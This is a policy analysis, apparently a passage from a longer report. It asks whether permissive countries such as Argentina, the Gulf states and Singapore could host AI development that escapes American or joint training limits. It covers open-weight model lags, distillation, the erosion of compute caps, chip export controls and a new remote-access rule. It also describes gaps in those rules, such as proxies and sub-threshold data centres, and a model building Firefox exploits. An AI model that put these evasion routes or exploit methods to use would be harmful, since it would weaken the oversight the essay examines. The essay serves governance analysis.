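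Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by an Argentine law firm, says the bill would let a company do business through AI agents without any employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated". The company's bylaws could send disputes to arbitration under foreign law, and public registries could not add restrictions of their own. Milei described such companies as "non-human corporations" that need not have human shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. But *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the draft still requires a human in charge.

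The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that an AI agent, unlike a human chief executive, cannot go to prison, so it is unclear what would deter a company run by AI from breaking the law. This problem matters much less for a frontier laboratory, which has human directors and already has limited liability. A laboratory that wanted to escape a cap on training would care more about Milei's promise not to regulate AI, which a later government could break. The company law was still a bill in late September, when Culshaw (2026) reported in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* that technology analysts were calling it a leap into the void.

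OpenAI is the one frontier developer with a large plan for Argentina. It intends to build Stargate Argentina, a $25 billion data centre project in Patagonia, with an Argentine partner. The planned capacity is 500 megawatts (Cawley, *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia*, 2026), half that of Stargate UAE. OpenAI announced the project in October 2025, so it cannot have been a response to the bill. Investors are looking at Patagonia for its cool climate, renewable energy, shale gas and empty land (Reuters, *Tech companies look to Argentina’s windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers*, 2026).

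Even the data centre may not be built soon. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026) warns that Argentina's grid barely meets existing demand and that announcing an investment is very different from making one. The country has 29 data centres, compared with 5,427 in the United States. In June, Argentina joined Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure technology supply chains, which makes it an unlikely refuge for a company that the US government wants back.

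### Which parts of the industry could move

Data centres can move most easily while the home government allows it, as the plans for Patagonia and the Gulf show. A limit on electricity or building sites in the United States would probably send many of them abroad. A limit on training by American companies would do so only if the companies expected Washington to ignore training they did abroad.

New start-ups have the best chance of avoiding controls on leaving. An engineer who resigns, flies to Singapore and founds a company has no model weights or chips to export. But the start-up would need a huge number of chips to compete at the frontier, and the US government could block its access to them. The start-up could more easily build products or smaller models, including ones based on open-weight models.

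Individual teams could work in a foreign office if their research needed little computing power. But their employer would still be American, so the US government could bar it from sending them restricted models. The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States, which suggests that moving a team abroad would not exempt it from a similar order.

A whole frontier laboratory is much less likely to move abroad without its government's consent. The Redwood essay makes one exception, for a company so far ahead that it could abandon its American assets and still lead. That is also the company a government worried about catastrophic risk would most want to stop.

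## What could a permissive country build without a leading company?

A permissive country that fails to attract a frontier laboratory could still get an advanced AI model. It could adapt an open-weight model, train its own model on a stronger one's answers, or pay to train a frontier model from scratch. The first two options are much cheaper, but they work only while others keep making strong models available.

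### Starting from an open-weight model

The UAE's K2-Think and Singapore's national model both started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A developer that starts from an existing model can skip pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It can then spend a much smaller budget on adding what it wants, such as a local language or better mathematical reasoning.

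The result depends heavily on the starting model, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights secret. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's delay in days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the same index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

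Other measurements mostly give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026, but at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from between six and ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber skills. Epoch AI therefore found a longer lag in cyber skills than in general ability, while CAISI found a shorter one.

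Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model would handle new work. All these estimates use closed models that outsiders can test, but as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

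A model half a year behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A permissive country could become a base for attacks like these without a frontier model.

A permissive country would not need many chips to run a useful model either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The smaller models still had to come from a developer willing to publish them.

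### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used distillation to train several Qwen models on the outputs of its own model, R1. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A small country could therefore get much of a strong model's mathematical ability cheaply, as long as the model it trained was not too small.

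American officials believe that Chinese companies have relied on this method to keep up. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid their requests behind resellers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and say it made development significantly faster and cheaper.

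Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to explain how companies with far less compute could stay close to the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, doubts that companies with so little compute invent better methods faster, because they have fewer chips for experiments and less money to hire top researchers. Copying published ideas helps them, but richer companies can copy too. Distillation is the best explanation he found, since it helps the company that is behind much more than the one in front.

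Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The volumes in the American allegations are large enough to matter, because about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. But a distilled model may do better on familiar tests than on other work, and distillation can't fully replace reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. If the saving were fivefold, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still have only half of what it needed. Calling distillation "the core" of the strategy therefore seems too strong as an explanation of the whole catch-up, though it may describe what the companies set out to do.

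A developer in a permissive country could use distillation too, but American companies forbid it in their terms of use and could block the developer's accounts. The developer could avoid that problem by using an open-weight model as the teacher, because nobody else can monitor queries to a model running on the developer's own machines. Either way, the student model mostly approaches its teacher's level, so distillation would help a permissive country catch up with a paused frontier much more than pass it.

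### Paying for a frontier model

A country can train a model from scratch without a leading company. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A frontier model would cost far more. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that a group of democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years. He expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

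Leicht argued that European countries, together with Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, could afford to build their own model, and that only this would make them certain of keeping access to advanced AI. He thought it probably wouldn't happen, because a finance ministry would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence.

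The project would also need American technology. Leicht guessed that it would take about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each does the work of at least two H100s, so together they would equal at least 6 million H100s. All countries other than the United States and China had about 4 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, by the rough estimate from Epoch AI's data. Leicht doubted that the US government, having just called Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners, would let them buy the chips to build their own version.

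His other worry was about coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. The best ones are American, and engineers who lost access to them would work much more slowly. Open-weight models have since weakened this objection. If they trail the best models by three to seven months, losing American agents would set a project back but still leave it with coding agents.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers against building frontier models because catching up looks very hard. It recommends that they instead bargain for access by hosting data centres, buying shares in AI companies and, if necessary, threatening to side with China. This advice suits a country that wants to use the best AI, but it would be less useful to one that wanted to attract work both leading powers had forbidden, since neither would then have that work to offer.

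A joint project among democracies would probably not be a haven from regulation anyway. Any EU members would bring the project under the bloc's rules, which include the only legal requirement for model evaluations that Schwab and colleagues found in their sample. Leicht's figure is more useful for estimating what a permissive country would have to spend to reach a frontier that keeps advancing.

### How a compute limit wears off

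The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls quickly, because developers keep finding better algorithms and cleaner training data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. A country can therefore train more capable models every year with the same chips.

Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use and the estimates depend on benchmarks that models soon master.

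*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three older estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a faster fall, of 16- to 60-fold a year, among the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. That measure suits a country trying to catch up, because such a country can choose the known method that needs the least compute. The result also includes the later stages of training, which a well-known older estimate of threefold a year largely left out.

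More recent data from OpenAI also suggest that the older estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs could explain part of the acceleration, so algorithmic progress has not necessarily sped up sevenfold.

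*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a February 2026 agreement by the Emirati company G42, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip maker Cerebras to install an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India. It could do up to 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose a permissive country had a machine like this and could buy no more chips. Running steadily at 40 percent of its top speed, the machine would do 10²⁵ operations in about 36 days.

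Now suppose the country wants a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today, ten times California's threshold. Its training run is too small by a factor of 100. If the required compute falls by a factor g each year, the number of years it must wait is

t = log(100) / log(g)

At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, a 100-fold gap would take two years to close. Distillation could shorten that wait. If it saved a factor of five, the gap would be 20-fold.

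| Yearly fall in the compute required | Wait for a 100-fold gap | Wait for a 20-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

The second column of waits probably counts some savings twice, because distillation and other data from stronger models may already account for part of the measured progress.

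The country could also run its machine for longer, which would help most if algorithmic progress were slow. A run of about a year would supply 10²⁶ operations and cut the gap to a factor of 10. At the tenfold rate this would save almost no time, since the country would wait one year and then train for another. At the twofold rate it would have its model after about 4.3 years instead of 6.7.

The waits could be longer than those in the table, because some improvements work best in large training runs. Ho describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many other innovations also save more compute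 at larger scales. A country with one modest supercomputer would get less from these innovations than a frontier company does.

A compute cap in a leading power would become less effective over time for the same reason. At the tenfold rate, a government that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would have to lower the cap to 10²⁵ a year later to keep the same capability out of reach. It would also have to regulate data centres a tenth the size, which more companies and countries can afford.

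Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. Better algorithms would not weaken a loss limit, because it applies to what a model can do after pretraining, not to the compute used to train it. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. A loss limit would also be harder to check than a compute limit in a country that refused to cooperate, because outsiders can see a large data centre but can't measure a secret model's loss.

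### What a joint pause would change

If the United States alone limited AI development, permissive countries could keep downloading Chinese models. A joint US-Chinese limit would be much harder to get around. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists key open-weight releases since 2023, and all four from 2026 are Chinese. Amazon published Ergo after Lambert's October lecture, but a joint limit could cover it too.

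The models available to a permissive country would depend on whether the limit covered publication as well as training. If the leading powers capped training but let companies publish their models, Chinese laboratories could train models up to the cap and release them. Permissive countries would then have models about as capable as any that the United States and China allowed. If the limit also forbade publication, the supply of new models from the leading powers would stop.

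The supply of open models could shrink even without a pause. Ho notes that Alibaba has shown signs of favouring closed releases and that Meta has wavered, although Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek published R1. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Models that companies had already published would stay available, and people abroad could keep improving them. Developers could add reinforcement learning, connect the models to better software tools, or train them for one dangerous task. A country that saved Kimi K3.1 Pro before a pause would have a model that was about two months behind the public frontier at release. It might make that model considerably more capable without doing its own pretraining.

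A pause could also slow the algorithmic progress that catching up depends on. Ho observes that many of the most important advances came from companies with plenty of compute, and that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. If a pause ended those experiments, the tenfold yearly fall might drop to roughly twofold, and the wait in the example would grow from two years to more than six. A cap on only the largest training runs would still allow most experiments. Companies might even put more effort into efficiency, and anything they published would help developers in permissive countries.

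Leicht's cost estimate for his project rises with delay because the frontier keeps advancing. If a pause held the frontier still, each year of algorithmic progress would instead make it cheaper to reach. The total cost would not fall tenfold in a year, since the project also has to pay for staff, buildings and experiments. Cheaper operation would help too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That fall might slow as well if the leading companies stopped releasing new models.

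### When a permissive country would matter

Winter-Levy and colleagues sort the futures that middle powers face by how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of open models and other cheap options, a gap they call the "frontier premium". They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World, and their other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage. They wanted to work out how middle powers could prosper, but the same variables help to show when a permissive country could undermine limits elsewhere.

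In Chokepoint World, a few companies gain enormously from large amounts of compute, block distillation and keep their methods secret. A permissive country could then build only much weaker models. Criminals might still misuse those models, but the country's loose rules would have little effect on how the most powerful AI develops.

If progress is fast and the gap is small, a permissive country could have systems close to the frontier, though always some months behind. The Firefox attacks show that such systems could do serious damage. The leading powers would at least have seen the same abilities first and had a few months to prepare.

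Tight limits in the leading powers would slow the frontier, so how far a permissive country was behind would matter more. If the gap were large when the limits began, the country might need years to close it, and governments could use that time to negotiate. If the gap were small, the country would soon have a model as capable as any in the United States or China, and its next improvement could put it ahead. A permissive country would matter most if it pulled ahead, because it could then be the first to develop a capability that both leading powers had chosen to delay.

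Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai trail the frontier by a few months, but they have far more experience of training large models than anyone in Singapore or the UAE. Their gap is therefore a poor guide to how far behind a permissive country would be on its own. If China joined a pause, its companies could no longer make the next advance and give it away. A permissive country would have to make that advance itself, probably on American chips.

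## How free are the Gulf states and Singapore to set their own rules?

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore can pass whatever AI laws they like, or none. But none of them can make advanced chips, and the best ones come from American companies that need their government's permission to export them. The US government has used that power to decide which customers a foreign data centre may serve, but not yet to limit what those customers train.

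### Data centres in the Gulf

The UAE has the region's biggest planned AI campus, a 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi announced during President Trump's visit in 2025. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, the company leading the project. An Emirati regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous training run by G42 would therefore have to confront one of the most powerful people in the country.

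Most of the planned campus does not exist yet. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the 1-gigawatt first phase, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. In September 2026, its first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the full plan, were still due to come online by the end of the year.

Even 200 megawatts could support a great deal of training. An Nvidia GB300 chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. At 40 percent of their top speed, they would do about 10²⁰ operations a second and reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A run ten times as large would take about four months.

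Most of this hardware is meant for American companies such as OpenAI. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Oracle is helping G42 build Stargate UAE.

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 Humain set a target of about 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and planned to open its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, in 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. It also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI, so a foreign laboratory would use much of the planned capacity, as in the UAE.

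### Why American companies looked abroad

American companies were looking to the Gulf because they were running short of places to build data centres at home, not to escape AI safety rules. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area. In another poll, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, so a change of government might not help the companies much.

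Electricity is the other obstacle. New power lines and generators can take much longer to build than a data centre, and the International Energy Agency estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted some foreign equipment for the grid. The restrictions may protect the grid from foreign interference, but they could also make data centres wait longer for a connection.

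In late November, Essaid (2026) suggested in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty over American policy and turmoil at Nvidia could give the Gulf's technology companies an advantage. The advantage is limited because the Gulf's data centres also depend on the US government and Nvidia.

### The Iranian attacks

The Gulf states used to offer investors safety as well as cheap energy. That changed after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

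In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted.

Emirati officials then began to rethink the campus. According to The Straits Times, the first phase will go ahead with added protection, but the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials have considered air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine whether the changes would affect costs or completion dates.

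*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum expected big companies to stay. OpenAI's continued work on Stargate UAE supports that view so far, but a company partway through a $30 billion project is less free to leave than one choosing its next site. A laboratory trying to escape an American training cap would have an extra problem, because it would want the American government to protect it while it avoided that government's rules.

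The war has also given Gulf investors a reason to build elsewhere. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* describes plans by the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, Mistral AI and a French public bank for up to 3 gigawatts of data centres across France. An Emirati investment package in Germany includes about 1 gigawatt more. These data centres would be under French, German and EU law, so Emirati money may pay for computing power in places with stricter AI rules than the UAE has.

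### The conditions on Gulf chips

In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Cutting those ties was a large concession for a country that had tried to do business with both countries. The agreement also gave the US government something to lose, because a quarrel with the UAE could endanger Emirati investment in American projects.

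In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. That is far less than either company's long-term plans require, so each would have to keep seeking US approval for more.

AGSI points out that these restrictions also affect whether Gulf data centres can make money, because they limit whom the owners can serve. European AI companies are attractive customers partly because they raise fewer security concerns in Washington than Chinese ones. The US government therefore influences which customers the Gulf data centres take, but the conditions it has made public concern China and the security of the chips. Under those conditions, an approved customer could use the chips for a training run of any size.

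### Foreign law on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed an unusual way to attract foreign customers, which is to let other countries' laws apply inside its data centres. The Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. The idea resembles an embassy, where the host country agrees not to exercise some of its normal powers. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

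- A private hub would be for the exclusive use of a foreign government, which would agree its terms with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub would be run by a company, with a foreign country's law applying under an agreement between the two governments.
- A virtual hub would let a provider store customers' data under the law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia had designated for the purpose.

The consultation closed in May 2025 with the law still a draft. If Saudi Arabia enacted it in that form, a French hospital could keep patient records in Riyadh and have French courts decide who could demand to see them. The draft mainly addresses such concerns about data and does not set rules for training AI models.

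The Saudi law might be useless or even harmful to a company avoiding an American cap, because a hub under American law could be subject to that cap. A hub under the law of a country with no cap would be more attractive, but only if Saudi Arabia agreed to designate that country. In both cases, American export controls would still apply to the chips, because a Saudi law cannot cancel the conditions of an American licence.

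### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the UAE, Qatar, Israel and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain programme that Argentina joined in June.

According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, and any specific measures depend on later decisions by the signatories. They agreed on common definitions of what they want to protect. Sensitive technologies, for example, include software, components and knowledge whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The signatories also proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security.

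The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. Beijing took it as hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". A neutral hub that signs even a non-binding document like this one therefore does some damage to its relations with China.

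The declaration aims to keep technology away from the wrong people, so the UAE could host an enormous training run by an American company without breaching it. An earlier Pax Silica text favors restriction even less. In it, nearly three dozen countries committed in June to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

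The United States has been asking its partners for light AI rules, so light rules in the Gulf and Singapore do not show independence from Washington. Their independence would face a real test only if the United States restricted its own developers and then asked its partners to do the same. Washington would then have to explain why it had reversed its position within a few months or years.

### Singapore and Johor

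Singapore requires little of AI developers. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019 and extended to generative AI in 2024, is voluntary, and so is AI Verify, a government-backed set of tests. Binding laws cover particular harms, such as misuse of personal data and deepfakes of election candidates. No general law requires a licence to train a powerful model.

A developer would have trouble finding room to train one there, though. Singapore is a small, crowded island with little renewable energy of its own. Data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020, and the government held back new ones from 2019 until 2022. In 2024 the government published a plan to provide at least 300 megawatts of additional capacity, less than a third of Stargate UAE's first phase.

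Much of the demand has gone to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where land is cheaper and there is more power. A company can keep its headquarters, bank and lawyers in Singapore while running its chips in Johor, but it then has to satisfy the governments of Singapore, Malaysia and the United States. Malaysia tightened its controls in July 2025 and now requires companies to notify it 30 days before they export or re-export American AI chips.

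This division of work makes it harder to see who is using the chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the servers would end up. Officials said the servers had gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The charge was fraud because Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It can still punish people who lie to a supplier to get around them.

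A bigger case concerns Megaspeed, a company that was building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the company reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Singapore's investigation of the company was still under way in mid-November.

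Such cases helped to damage Singapore's standing in Washington. Within a day of Singapore signing the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil would need a licence. Singapore's government responded by promising to cooperate. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes an official statement that the government does not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

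Within days of Singapore losing easy access to American technology, Prime Minister Wong said that it could help the United States check how companies in the country use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments then agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to the technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Wong was talking about diversion to China, but a government would also need checks on who uses which chips to enforce a training cap abroad.

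### The rule on overseas data centres

The new licences for the five countries are part of a wider American rule that took effect on 19 November. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

This had been legal because the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that shipping an advanced chip to Beijing could therefore require a licence, but a data centre in Johor could let a company in Beijing use the same chip without one.

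The rule now requires a licence to send or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A company counts as based there if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is there, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

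"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, they would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. The rule sets no explicit limit on training runs, but it leaves a Chinese company with too little rented computing power at any one site for frontier training.

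According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between two buildings. The rule also applies if an operator first uses its chips for a permitted customer and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold. An operator that already served Chinese companies at that level must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports.

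The rule still has gaps. It depends on what the person handling the chips knows, and Chinese customers could use other companies to hide their identity. Several small, unconnected data centres could each stay below the threshold. They would not help much with training one large model but could supply plenty of computing power for running existing ones. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge parts of the rule in court.

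Garekar warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Whether it does depends on how many American and other permitted customers replace the Chinese ones. The rule gives American companies an advantage because it exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States from the new licences for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Singapore's ministries mentioned this exemption in their response, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

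The exemption would also discourage an American laboratory from moving its headquarters to Singapore. If the laboratory became a Singaporean company with no American parent, it would lose the exemption and need one of these licences to bring advanced chips into the country.

### Would these states follow an American limit?

Suppose the United States banned American companies from training any model using more than 10²⁶ operations, anywhere in the world. OpenAI would have to obey in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. The UAE could refuse to copy the rule, but this would make little difference to data centres whose tenants are American.

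G42 is a harder case because it is an Emirati company with its own chips. Starting a larger training run on those chips might not involve any export or transfer, so the existing controls might not apply. Washington could threaten to refuse the next shipment. It could also limit training in future licences, using the November rule as a model. That rule sets a numerical threshold that applies worldwide and continues to apply after the chips are delivered.

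The threat would be weaker the more chips G42 had already received. The 200 megawatts of chips in the earlier example could complete a run ten times the size of the cap in about four months. The chips would eventually break or fall behind newer ones, but that could take years. Washington has the most power over chips that have not yet been delivered, and it is approving those deliveries now, when it has no cap to set as a condition.

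The UAE would have other reasons to comply. It relies on American companies to complete and operate much of the campus, and American forces are stationed near the site. It has already given up AI ties with China, which were probably worth more to it than an uncertain future as a haven. But Gulf investors are putting money into American data centres, so a president might hesitate to punish them, or exempt a friendly government from the limit.

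Singapore would probably give way sooner than the Gulf states. It has less room for data centres, and its economy depends on its reputation with foreign companies and governments. Its offer to help with American checks suggests it values continued access to chips more than the right to let everyone use them. But it made that offer in response to licences that would hurt its businesses immediately, and it might resist a training limit it considered unnecessary.

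The evidence therefore suggests that the Gulf states and Singapore would follow an American limit on large training runs if Washington insisted. They seem much more likely to serve as havens for start-ups such as Manus and for research teams that need few chips. Work by these groups could still be dangerous if it produced training methods that others then used in larger data centres.

### What would make them freer

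Good Chinese chips would weaken Washington's position most. Joshi cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52 percent of the AI infrastructure projects the center tracked worldwide. A Gulf state could switch suppliers only if Chinese companies made enough competitive chips to export many of them, and Huawei still makes far too few.

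A partial switch to Chinese chips would also be risky. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. A Gulf state that ordered a few thousand Ascend chips could therefore lose access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia ones. Switching would make sense only if the state had a large and reliable supply of Chinese chips.

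Even then, the effect would depend on China's policy. If only the United States limited AI, Chinese suppliers would have strong reason to sell chips to a state that refused to adopt the same limits. If China joined the United States in limiting AI, it could attach the same conditions to its own chips.

The US government could also give away its leverage. If it approved several gigawatts of Gulf data centres before adopting a cap, the region would have enough hardware to train advanced models for years without another delivery. American negotiators would find it much easier to obtain conditions on training now, while Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are still waiting for most of their chips, than after the data centres open.

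## Would safety research and testing move to middle powers?

A team of safety researchers is much easier to move than a data centre, and Singapore or the UAE could probably host one without upsetting Washington. But besides a permissive law, researchers need access to the models they study, computing power for experiments, skilled colleagues, and enough authority that developers and governments act on what they find. Middle powers have skilled people and some computing power, but they depend on American companies and the US government for access to the most capable models.

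### What safety work needs

AI companies decide whether outsiders can test a model before release, whether to switch off its filters for them, and whether to show them its full reasoning. The US government increasingly influences these decisions. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of powerful models for the US government before any other trusted partner sees them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Foreign testers therefore get access after the US government, if they get it at all.

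Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Testers usually send requests to a model that runs on the developer's chips. Researchers who want to look inside an open-weight model need chips of their own, but not many. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, ten H100s can hold the model in memory, and a somewhat larger cluster could run experiments on it. Many universities could afford that. Studying how training produces a fault can cost far more, because researchers may have to train a large model several times.

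The United States has the most AI researchers, but other countries can build strong safety teams. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI models reliably act as intended. Some of its former researchers have since launched a research organisation called Sequent and hope to raise $100 million to $150 million, according to X-Risk Daily's *US government orders Anthropic to shut down frontier models* (2026).

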